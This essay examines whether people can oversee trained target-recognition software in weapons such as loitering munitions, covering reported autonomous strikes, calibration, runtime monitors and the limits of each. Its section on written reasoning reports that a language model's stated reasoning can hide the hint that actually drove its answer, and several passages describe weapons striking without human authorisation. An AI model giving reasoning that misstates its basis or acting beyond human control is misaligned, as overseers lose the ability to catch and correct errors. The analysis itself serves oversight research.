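# Can humans monitor the AI components of a weapon while it is operating?

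## What it means to monitor a learned component in a weapon

Many modern weapons contain software that engineers trained instead of writing line by line. To build a target recogniser, for example, developers show a program thousands of labelled pictures and let it adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels. A learned component is a part of a weapon's software whose behaviour comes from such training. Monitoring it means following what it does while the weapon is in use, closely enough that somebody can act on its mistakes. This is hard partly because a person can't understand the component's behaviour by reading its parameters. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) notes that neither users nor developers can reliably trace how a large trained network gets from an input to an output.

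Learning and autonomy are separate properties. The Israeli Harpy, a radar-homing munition from the late 1980s, attacks by itself using simple tracking functions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes such weapons as predictable and treats those built on modern trained models as a different regulatory problem. A weapon can also use a trained model to recognise objects while leaving every decision to attack to a person.

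### From launch to impact

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that searches an area for a target before it attacks. At a winter demonstration in 2026, the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors flew one with onboard recognition software from Scaleout, a Swedish company. People set the limits beforehand. These included a map, which a human drew, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). Someone pressed a button to start the mission, and a pilot stood by to take over. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds, its software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other objects it had found, and the drone flew there and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds.

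Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the software module by module, for a separate arctic test on another airframe. The two flights may have run different code, but the paper shows where such a system uses machine learning. The trained part is the object detector, a small neural network called YOLOv8 Nano. It processes about 30 camera frames a second and outputs a class (a radar vehicle, say), a box around the object, a confidence score and the time for each object it finds. A 200-second search at that rate produces about 6,000 frames, far more than a person could check one by one.

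Ordinary code, using formulas written by engineers, handles the rest. It calculates the distance to the object, averages successive position estimates, scores the candidates and passes on the highest-scoring one. If the target disappears behind cover, the code steers the drone towards the target's last known position. Once the detector finds the target again with enough confidence, a standard control formula corrects the course 30 to 50 times a second until the drone arrives.

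All of this code takes the detector's answer as given, as the distance calculation shows. The drone has no depth sensor, so the software uses the known size of the object's class:

distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the picture

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the box is 10 pixels tall, and the detector has labelled the object a vehicle 3 metres high. The formula gives a distance of 300 metres. If the object is actually a van 2 metres high, the true distance is 200 metres, so the estimate is 50% too large even though the code worked correctly. Averaging over many frames brought position estimates to within 1 or 2 metres in Scaleout's tests, but it would not remove this error if every frame repeated the wrong label. A weapon can therefore go to the wrong object even after engineers have thoroughly verified its ordinary code.

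These flights were demonstrations. The nearest public case of a weapon in combat is the Hornet, a loitering munition made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who says that Ukraine used that many in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet finds its way by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Forces News reports that it transmits only from far behind the Russian front lines, so its operator sees nothing for part of the flight. The software then highlights and ranks objects, and an operator approves one, according to UNITED24 Media, which cites the German newspaper BILD. Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym*, which draws partly on Russian analysis of wreckage,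 puts the lock-on at half a kilometre and the attack speed at 200 km/h, leaving about nine seconds between lock-on and impact.

Rozouvan also quotes a reference work that credits the Hornet with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement", which fits poorly with an operator's approval. The phrase may describe what the system can do, while BILD describes how crews use it. The maker has not disclosed how much of the final approach is learned. Some guidance software follows a patch of pixels, which ordinary code can do. Newer products can recognise the object again after it has passed through shadow or behind trees, an ability that the Ukrainian developer Azhnyuk described to the Kyiv Independent.

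### Three activities under one name

People say "monitoring" for three activities that involve different staff and different clocks.

One kind of monitoring is watching a single engagement in order to intervene. An engagement is one application of force to one target, from the target's selection to impact or abort. The person watching is the operator who approved the target or, if the weapon selects targets itself, a supervisor who can override it. They have seconds, or at best a few minutes, to establish whether the object is a proper target.

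Monitoring can also mean watching the component's health during a mission, over minutes or hours. Onboard software collects the data, and a technician or ground crew reads them. Scaleout says that its software records processor load, memory and battery. In a later test described by Tom's Hardware, the company cut the connection to a computer in its Uppsala laboratory. The computer kept running and stored its detections. When reconnected, it first sent a heartbeat (a short signal that it was still running), then critical alerts, reports of drift, model updates and telemetry. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in their relation to the right answer, that makes earlier test results unreliable. Telemetry is data about the system's state. The test involved ground equipment, so it provides little evidence about a munition under fire. Health data can also miss recognition errors, since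 a recogniser can mistake a bus for a missile launcher while load, memory and battery readings are all normal.

The third activity is tracking a weapon's performance across many missions, over weeks or months, to correct or withdraw it. This falls to developers, test staff and the commanders or officials who can ground a system. It can reveal errors that a single crew would probably miss. Suppose a recogniser picks the wrong object in one attack out of 100. A crew that flies 20 missions has an 82% chance of never seeing this error, whereas 10,000 launches would produce about 100 cases.

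Counting those cases requires ground truth, meaning a record of what the target really was that doesn't rely on the component's output. Published figures rarely include it. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. Azhnyuk claims from preliminary results that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with his products. Both figures concern hits, so a drone that flies accurately into the wrong truck could improve them.

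### In, on and out of the loop

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives the usual definitions of three common phrases for the human role in an engagement. With a human in the loop, the weapon applies force only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without authorisation, but a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does so without authorisation or supervision.

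Perennial Autonomy's smaller Bumblebee drone belongs to the first group because its software identifies possible targets and the operator chooses among them, a source close to the company told Janes (2026). The Cipher Brief's example of supervised autonomy is Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which attacks incoming drones without approval for each one. When a drone attacks with no radio link, the operator is out of the loop. Ruberry (2026) reported a lethal case in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. According to The Cipher Brief, most systems still keep a person in or on the loop.

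The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out. They also apply better to a moment in an attack than to a weapon. In the arrangement Hindustan Times calls standard in Ukraine, an operator designates the target and software flies the weapon for the last seconds, holding its lock even if jamming cuts the link. The operator is in the loop when choosing the target. After that, the operator is on the loop if the link holds and the weapon accepts an abort order, and out of the loop otherwise. Simmons-Edler and colleagues likewise describe munitions that switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during use.

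Being in the loop also does not guarantee that a person can intervene. According to Wood and Rebera, people may not understand the system well enough, may be unable to follow every step, may be too slow, or may defer to the machine. A high volume of targets makes these problems worse. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that searches drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 71 an hour around the clock. People still validate the targets, but The Cipher Brief asks at what point their approval becomes a rubber stamp.

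### Frozen, updated and learning models

What there is to monitor depends on whether and when the component changes. A frozen model keeps the same parameters until the next approved software version. A model updated between missions is also fixed in flight, but its owners retrain and replace it often, so a drone may carry a different model a few days later. A component that learns in operation changes its own parameters using data it receives after fielding, possibly during an attack.

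If the model is frozen, the software in use is the same software that was tested, and new errors come from new conditions. If the model is updated frequently, investigators must also know which version was on board. If it learns during operation, they can't be sure of even that. Wood and Rebera observe that when a system can rewrite its own program in use, nobody can say with certainty afterwards what code was running.

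Public evidence indicates that the first two are in use but includes no confirmed case of the third. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that drones in Ukraine could not adapt to battlefield conditions without human fine-tuning, and that operators had to modify and train the models for new environments. In September 2026 *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an article by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security News Wire, reviewed the year's reported attacks by drones without a human in the loop and concluded that none showed AI adapting to battlefield data. Makers keep their software secret, so there could be an undisclosed exception.

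Advertising blurs the distinction. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* is about a partnership between Scaleout and AI Verse, a company that supplies artificial training images. The method is federated learning, in which several sites train on their own footage and share only the resulting changes to the model. According to Ultralytics (2026), which makes the YOLO detector, Scaleout's ground station selects useful frames from drone footage, an operator labels them, the station retrains the detector, and a new model of about 10 megabytes goes back to the drones. This takes hours or days instead of the previous weeks or months. Ultralytics adds that retraining on the ground is practical because a drone's small computer can run a finished model, but retraining takes far more computing power.

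The system is therefore updated between missions. The speed of those updates is a vendor's claim, and Tom's Hardware reports that the system has had no official NATO order or combat use. Scaleout says that new versions can go out to whole swarms "without manual intervention". If nobody approves each version, updating between missions differs little from learning in operation, which matters for oversight and legal review.

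### Legal review

Legal review is a state's assessment of whether it can lawfully use a new or modified weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers usually do this work with test data from engineers. Legal review differs from a commander's judgment about a particular attack and from technical certification, which Areej describes as showing that a system meets certain requirements under specified conditions at one point in time. Monitoring matters to the review in two ways. If reviewers rely on a supervisor's ability to stop the weapon, the supervisor must actually be able to stop it. Records from later missions can also show whether the test results the reviewers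 accepted still hold.

### The monitoring chain

For a person to stop a mistaken attack, a series of things has to go right in order.

| Link in the chain | What has to happen | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The recogniser's error leaves some trace, such as low confidence | The wrong answer comes with high confidence |
| Runtime monitor | Software that checks the component while it runs raises an alarm | No alarm, or so many that people ignore them |
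| Data link | Radio carries the picture and the alarm to the supervisor | Jamming, terrain or distance cuts the signal |
| Display | The screen makes the problem visible | A box marks the target and nothing marks the doubt |
| Supervisor | The person notices, understands and decides | The person is busy elsewhere or trusts the machine |
| Command | An abort order reaches the weapon, which accepts it | The return signal fails, or the design has no abort order |
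| Effect | The weapon turns away or disarms before impact | Too little time or height remains |

If each of the seven links in the chain worked 95% of the time and they failed independently, the whole chain would work about 70% of the time. Real failures are not independent, since the same jamming can block both the live picture and the abort order. Some failures can be bypassed. A supervisor with a live picture may spot an error that the runtime monitor missed, and a monitor that can trigger an abort on board needs neither radio nor human. Without such a bypass, the attack continues if any one link fails.

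Later correction is less demanding because the information can arrive late. Scaleout's drone writes each detection to an onboard database and sends the record when a connection returns. A one-way munition can seldom send its log later, because the impact is likely to destroy the log or leave it in enemy hands. Developers and commanders then have only what the weapon transmitted before impact, the unit's note of which model version it launched, and perhaps footage from another drone that shows what the target was. Developers can still use these to trace a fault, and commanders can ground the version that has it. They need to act quickly, because at the Hornet's reported rate of use, about 110 a day, another thousand launches take about nine days.

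## What a running model shows about its own errors

A person can stop a mistaken attack only if there is some sign of the mistake. Engineers can read every number inside the recogniser while it runs, but those numbers describe the software's calculation, and a supervisor needs to know about the object on the ground.

### Observability

Control engineers, who design autopilots and similar systems, call a system observable if someone who sees only its outputs over time can work out its internal state. Ravindra (2025), in *Sensor Importance towards Observability Degree via Shapley Values*, sets out the standard test for a linear system, one whose state changes by the same matrix multiplication at every step:

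xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ

yₖ = C xₖ

The state xₖ is a list of n numbers, such as position and speed. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next. The matrix C describes what the sensors pick up, which gives the readings yₖ. The first reading equals C times the starting state, the second equals CA times it, the third CA² times it, and so on. An engineer can stack these matrices into one:

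O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]

The system is observable exactly when O has rank n, which means that no two starting states produce the same series of readings.

The state of a drone flying in a straight line at constant speed consists of its position and its speed. If a sensor reads 100 metres and a second later 130 metres, the speed must be 30 metres per second, so two position readings determine the whole state and O has rank 2. If the only sensor measures speed, it reads 30 every time, the position stays unknown however long the engineer waits, and O has rank 1. Ravindra points out that the total strength of the signal can be large while part of the state remains invisible. In this example, more speed readings would add to that total without revealing the drone's position.

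A frozen neural network easily passes this kind of test. Engineers can save the camera frame and every activation, which is the number a unit in the network produces for that frame. They can also recompute all the activations later from the frame alone, because the network's parameters are fixed.

The model's activations do not include the target's true identity. If a real missile launcher and an inflatable decoy give exactly the same picture, the activations will also be the same, and no analysis of them can separate the two cases. Usually the pictures differ a little, and the activations may contain statistical hints that an input is unusual, which a runtime monitor can try to detect. But the model can still label an unusual picture correctly or mislabel a familiar-looking one.

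Software engineers use "observability" more loosely, for the ability to measure and understand a running system through its logs and statistics. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. They describe machine-learning failures as silent, because the software makes a wrong decision without crashing or logging an error. Teams in six of the groups tracked statistics on their models' predictions, but teams in only four tracked what happened afterwards. Some teams also found that the system's own actions kept them from seeing whether it had made the best choice. When a website recommends one article, for example, its operators can't see how the reader would have responded to another. This problem is worse for weapons,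 because the impact may destroy the object that would have shown whether the software was right, and nobody may ever check the objects that the software passed over.

### Labels, boxes, heat maps and votes

The simplest thing to show a supervisor is the class label, which is the highest-scoring entry on a list that the developers fixed in advance. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) explains that such software can classify an object only if its library includes that object. If the list includes "truck" but not "ambulance", the detector will either ignore an ambulance or mislabel it.

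Even a correct label covers only part of what a supervisor has to decide. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the example of a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but does not account for nearby civilians. Some of its attacks could be unlawful even if every "tank" label was correct.

The box around an object shows only its position and size in the picture. A tight box around a bus looks equally precise whether the label reads "bus" or "launcher". *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tests three-dimensional object detectors on road scenes and scores the reliability of the class label separately from that of the object's position, size and orientation.

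Heat maps colour the parts of a picture that contributed most to a label's score, but they don't show what those parts were evidence for. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, recounts an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a network assessed a picture of a dog. The heat map of the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky looked very similar to the heat map of the evidence that it was a transverse flute. In the same way, a bright patch on a vehicle may reassure a supervisor that the software is using the right part of the picture, even when it has misidentified the vehicle.

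Engineers can also run several models on the same frame and display how much they disagree. This measures how much the answer depends on chance differences in training, such as each network's random starting values. If three models each make the same mistake on 10% of objects, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on 0.1% of objects. If they learned from the same pictures and tend to fail on the same objects, that figure could be as high as 10%, and the display would show perfect agreement whenever all three made the mistake.

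Disagreement between model outputs can be a weak signal of error even on familiar data. *Query2Uncertainty* tested deep ensembles, which combine separately trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Both gave poor estimates of their own reliability, and accuracy also fell. The test covered one benchmark and one kind of detector, so other systems may do better. Running several models also takes more computing power, which is scarce on a small munition.

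### Confidence and calibration

A supervisor who sees a confidence score of 0.95 can take it to mean that the label has a 95% chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores match its actual results. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors perform in new surroundings, a calibrated detector is right about 80% of the time when it reports 0.8.

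Engineers measure the mismatch by sorting n test detections into M bins according to their confidence, for example 0.9 to 1.0. They then compare accuracy with confidence in each bin. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the usual formula for the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|, summed over the bins m = 1 to M

Here |Bₘ| is the number of detections in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that were right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. The result is a weighted average of the gaps between accuracy and confidence. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also defines a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin.

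Suppose a recogniser labels 1,000 objects in testing, assigns each label a confidence of 0.95, and gets 950 of them right. All the detections fall in one bin, where accuracy equals confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The unit then moves to a new theatre with different vehicles, dust and light. The recogniser still assigns a confidence of 0.95 to each of the next 1,000 objects, but it gets only 800 right. The ECE is now |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15, and the number of wrong identifications has risen from 50 to 200.

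The supervisor sees a box, a label and the number 0.95 on both days, so a rule to attack only above 0.9 would let through all 200 errors. Calculating the new ECE requires knowing how many of the labels were right, and nobody has that ground truth at the moment of decision.

A crew could roughly estimate a recogniser's accuracy if somebody had independently identified even a few of the objects it labelled. Among 20 such objects, a recogniser that is 95% accurate would average one error, and one that is 80% accurate would average four. Investigators sometimes establish what the objects were afterwards, which can help the next crew but is too late for the crew operating the weapon at the time.

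Calibration often gets worse in new conditions. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work that found this decline when the data changed, even where the model kept part of its accuracy. Methods that estimate accuracy from confidence scores also get worse. But other work it cites found that larger models with more initial training data tended to be both more accurate and better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. A munition may not be able to use a larger model if its detector has to fit on an onboard computer.

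Engineers can correct scores with temperature scaling, which makes them all more or less extreme by the same factor. They choose the factor by comparing scores with known answers. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that the method assumes those answers come from the same kind of data as the model will process in use. Correcting the scores for a new theatre therefore requires labelled examples from it, which raises the problem of ground truth again.

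A recogniser can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for one group of objects. If 900 of the 1,000 test objects were in open country and 100 were in villages, and the recogniser identified 98% of the first group and 68% of the second correctly, it would be right on 882 plus 68, or 950, and the ECE would still be zero. The maximum calibration error would also be zero, because the bins group detections by score, not by place. A crew fighting in a village would then face a 32% error rate from a recogniser with a perfect calibration result. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* reports that real miscalibration can vary by class, object size and region.

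### Whether labels and explanations help people

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested how on-screen labels, of the kind that vision software produces, affect decisions to shoot. In 2024 they recruited trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, 54 for a first round and 27 others for a second. Each participant played a gunner operating a weapon remotely to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 short clips in which a person came into view and produced either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone). The right decision was to shoot if the person produced a weapon and hold fire otherwise. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect labels, and some had none. The researchers made the second round's clips darker and blurrier because they suspected that people had ignored the labels when they could see clearly.

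Labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. Overall, participants made the right decision 77.6% of the time with clear clips and 69.4% with blurred ones.

| Label on screen | Right decisions, clear clips | Right decisions, blurred clips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The paper attributes this breakdown to only one of its two series of clips, but the percentages average to the overall results, so the breakdown probably covers both.

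What the person was holding mattered much more. In one series, the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera. When a person in military clothing was shown with an incorrect label, the researchers' statistical model estimated a 94% chance of a right decision if the object was a rifle and 32% if it was the camera. With blurred clips, those figures fell to 87% and 20%. Participants were overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, even the wrong ones.

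This is weak evidence that labels make no difference at all. In one series of blurred clips, the estimated probability of a correct decision was 87% with incorrect labels and 70% with none, but the second round was too small to show whether this large gap was due to chance. The researchers limit their conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. A supervisor watching a poor video feed from a distant drone may rely on labels much more, and may then be prone to automation bias.

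The cadets saw labels without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether heat maps or other explanations would have helped. In his 2024 article, Wood argues that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair a system. If nobody supervises the weapon, nobody is there to read them. Explanations prepared before launch don't solve this problem, because nobody knows from what angle or in what light the weapon will encounter its target, and a list of every possibility would be too long to use. If somebody supervises the weapon, a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the error, and a full one may take too long to read. Wood also worries that good explanations would encourage armies to put people in charge of systems they barely know.

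Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In their framework for human oversight, catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. They write that effective oversight may require, among other things, explanations and displayed uncertainty. Both works argue from general principles and from research in other fields, so whether an explanation helps a weapon crew within seconds remains an open question. It seems most likely to help when it points to something the crew can check. For instance, a heat map that highlights the trees beside a vehicle gives the crew a reason to look again.

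### Written reasoning

The small detector on a drone produces only labels and numbers. Language models are more likely to be useful further from the target, for example in software that summarises intelligence reports or suggests targets to a headquarters. Many of these models can write out their reasoning before they give an answer, and a person or a second program can check it for problems.

This text can reveal errors that a heat map can't. If it states that a building is a command post because a certain report places a battalion there, an officer can look up the report. A misread date or an invented source may then be obvious.

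A model's written reasoning is an output of the same network as its answer, and it may not describe the calculation behind that answer. Researchers have tested this by putting a hint in a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Often the answer follows the hint but the reasoning gives other grounds for it. Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile because it can reveal misbehaviour that the final answer doesn't show, but finding no problem in the reasoning doesn't prove that nothing is wrong. The evidence comes mainly from general-purpose models on civilian tasks, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many targeting errors a reader would catch.

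Honest reasoning can also start from a false premise. If a vision component labels a bus "launcher, 0.95" and passes that on, a language model may reason flawlessly from the label to a recommendation to attack. Time also limits how much of the reasoning an operator can read. Reading 200 words takes about 50 seconds at ordinary speed, and the time between the Hornet's reported lock-on and impact was about nine seconds.

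### The opacity objection and its reply

Some people conclude that armed forces should not use components whose workings nobody can follow. The Forge, an Australian defence website, calls this the "black box" problem and connects it to leadership and military ethics. Wood and Rebera detail the objection. If users don't know what might cause a mistake, they can't tell which places, times or targets to rule out. If the weapon also attacks by itself beyond radio range, nobody can correct the mistake once the attack has begun. Fast retraining makes this worse, because developers may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it.

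Wood replies in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that trust has never depended on seeing inside whoever or whatever is trusted. Commanders can't inspect their soldiers' minds, and armies have long worked with dogs and other animals that sometimes disobey. A handler learns from long experience with a dog when it is likely to misbehave, and Wood thinks operators can develop a similar feel for a machine. A system that worked as intended across a huge variety of tests could earn trust in the same way, however opaque it was.

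In his 2024 article, Wood also says we should ask whether we can predict what a system will do in a given situation. A soldier who fires a radar-homing missile doesn't need to explain how it chooses its target, as long as they can predict when it will work and when it won't. And a commander can't know exactly what a soldier will do in an unmapped tunnel, since nobody knows what the soldier will find there.

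He is right that trust does not require seeing inside, and the decoy example shows that seeing inside would not be enough either. But his reply makes trust depend entirely on the record of past performance, which can be hard to use for a learned component. Older homing munitions often respond to a few physical signals, such as a radar's transmissions, so engineers can describe in advance much of what will fool them. A recogniser responds to combinations of pixels that nobody has listed, and it could fail in the new theatre from the calibration example without any visible change.

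The comparison with soldiers and dogs has similar gaps. An unsure soldier can say so and answer questions, and a nervous dog may behave differently, but the recogniser in the example outputs 0.95 either way. Soldiers also differ, so the rest may not share one soldier's blind spot, whereas thousands of drones carrying the same frozen model will all make the same mistake when they receive the same picture. A crew also needs time to learn how one version behaves, and may receive a retrained version a few days after learning it.

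Familiarity can make people more confident without making them more accurate if they seldom learn whether they identified the target correctly. Wood partly concedes this, noting that people who know an animal well don't always predict its behaviour well, and that they also need some technical knowledge. He and Rebera say that, other things being equal, commanders should not deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves on the alternatives, and should not deploy it at all if they don't understand what mistakes it might make.

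## Software that checks the model during operation

A runtime monitor checks a learned component's inputs, internal values or outputs during operation and raises an alarm if it detects a likely error. Developers can use one to try to catch errors that the component makes with high confidence. The alarm can alert a person or trigger a handover to a simpler onboard controller. Either way, the monitor helps only if it catches enough errors without flagging too many correct outputs.

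Software can most easily check whether the component is working in the conditions its developers intended. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a check for a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The check reads the aircraft's position and attitude and rejects any picture taken from outside the normal approach path. A drone could have similar rules for altitude, camera angle and time of day. Engineers can verify rules like these, but a drone could satisfy all of them and still misidentify an ambulance as a target. To catch that error, the software has to examine the picture itself or how the network responds to it.

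### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data used to train and test the component. To detect one, a monitor calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

The most common score starts from the raw numbers, called logits, that a classifier produces for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

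p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over the classes j = 1 to K

The maximum softmax score is the largest p_c, which is the model's ordinary confidence score. The software raises an alarm when this score falls below a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it is still competitive with more complicated scores.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. Suppose one picture produces logits of 10, 2 and 1 for launcher, truck and bus, and another produces 4, −4 and −5. Both get a launcher score of 0.9995, although the network responded much more weakly to the second picture. The energy score keeps that information:

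E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_j)

The energy is about −10 for the first picture and −4 for the second. A higher energy suggests a less familiar input.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, which are usually the activations in the layer just before the logits. Engineers run the training pictures through the network and record the average features μ_c of each class c. They also record how the features vary together, in a covariance matrix Σ. For a new picture with features e(x), the monitor calculates the squared distance to the nearest class:

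d²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training pictures varied less. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds 1 to d² in the first feature and 100 in the second.

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures whether an input is unfamiliar. The softmax and energy scores reflect the network's confidence in its choice among known labels, and the Mahalanobis distance reflects whether the features are unusual. In one experiment, they trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance rated a dog as more suspicious than a familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the network had not learned them.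 Familiar pictures can also get suspicious scores, for example when two labels fit. A recogniser might therefore trigger an alarm for a half-hidden tank but not for a civilian van that resembles a launcher.

Developers can add unfamiliar examples to the training data and train the network to give low-confidence answers on them. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on most of their tests but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by more than 10%. That loss would outweigh the better detection for a drone that has to recognise the same vehicles in dust or snow.

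Monitoring an object detector has another weakness, because the monitor can only score objects that the detector has put a box around. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors on everyday photographs containing objects outside their training classes. The monitoring methods correctly identified about 14% of the unknown objects that resembled known classes, and between 3% and 9% of those that were very different. The detectors put no box around most of the rest. An ambulance missed in this way will not become a target, but it may be next to one, and neither the monitor nor the screen will mark it.

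One of the detectors was YOLOv8, the family that Scaleout used on its test drone. Montoya and colleagues could test only scores calculated from YOLOv8's outputs, because they found no set of internal features that belonged to a single predicted object.

### Comparing activations with recorded ranges

A box monitor records the range of each activation while the network is getting things right. Dario and colleagues ran their training pictures through the runway detector, took the logits of every correct detection and sorted them into groups. For each group k they stored the lowest value l_kj and the highest value u_kj of each number j. During operation, the monitor accepts a detection with values a₁ to a_m if at least one box contains it:

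l_kj ≤ a_j ≤ u_kj for every j from 1 to m

The groups matter because a single box around all the correct detections could also accept combinations of values that never occurred in training. For example, if the correct detections had the values (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also accept (0, 1).

Engineers can also train a second, smaller network to recognise activation patterns that precede errors. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) did this to identify when a road-vehicle detector had missed a car, cyclist or pedestrian in the corridor ahead. The detector uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. For each channel (a grid of activations inside the detector), their software calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The small network uses these summaries from the last four frames to estimate the chance of a miss.

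Confidence scores were misleading for this task. The highest score was higher in frames with a missed object, probably because those frames tended to contain more objects overall. The activations did contain some information, but Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation and don't claim that it can assure safety by itself.

### Conformal prediction

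Conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Dario and colleagues cite applications to runway detection and railway signalling. In a basic version, engineers take n labelled pictures that they kept out of training and calculate a score for each:

sᵢ = 1 − the probability that the network gave to the true label

They choose a tolerable error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and call the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, q. With 999 pictures and an α of 0.05, q is the 950th score. For each new picture, the software keeps every label for which 1 − p_c is no larger than q. The guarantee is:

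P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

A monitor can then raise an alarm whenever the set contains several labels or none.

The guarantee requires the new picture and the n earlier ones to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering was equally likely. Moving to a new theatre breaks this assumption. The set may then miss the true label 20% of the time while the software still uses a figure of 5%.

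A weapon that picks its own target may break the assumption even in familiar conditions. The guarantee applies to an object drawn at random, whereas software like Scaleout's passes on the highest-scoring object. If the search area contains 50 harmless vehicles and no launcher, the software passes on the vehicle that the network scores as most like a launcher. The error rate among objects selected this way can be far above 5%. The set can also include only classes on the developers' list, and the guarantee, like a calibration result, holds only on average.

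### Consistency across frames and sensors

Consistency checks look for implausible outputs from the model, such as a vehicle whose label changes from truck to launcher and back within a second, an object that vanishes between frames, or a bounding box with impossible proportions.

A drone can also compare its detector with its other instruments. In the earlier example, the detector mistook a 2-metre van for a 3-metre vehicle, so the software put it 300 metres away when it was really at 200. Over flat ground, the drone can calculate the true distance from its altitude and the angle of its camera, without using the label. It can then calculate the height of the object:

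real height = distance × height in the picture ÷ focal length = 200 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 2 metres

The label implies a height of 3 metres, so the monitor has found a contradiction. This check needs flat ground or a terrain map, and a van of the right height would still pass. A thermal camera or radar could add checks, but Yatbaz and colleagues note that extra sensors just for monitoring are not always worth their cost, even in production cars. They would be harder to justify on a munition that flies once.

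Requiring several suspicious frames before an alarm should reduce false alarms, but by less than if errors in different frames were independent. Successive video frames show almost the same scene and often produce the same mistake. If the errors were independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of frames would wrongly flag at least four out of five about three times in 100,000. Yatbaz and colleagues found that, at a setting that caught 95% of the frames with a missed object, using four frames instead of one reduced the false-alarm rate from 81.8% to 75.9%.

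### Drift in a stream of inputs

Some changes are too small to notice in any single picture but add up over hours or days. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard test for them. Let x_t be a measurement at step t, for example the average brightness or the average energy score over the last minute, and let μ₀ be its normal average. The monitor calculates:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

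The allowance k makes the sum fall back towards zero in normal conditions. If x_t rises and stays high, the sum grows until it passes a limit h and triggers the alarm.

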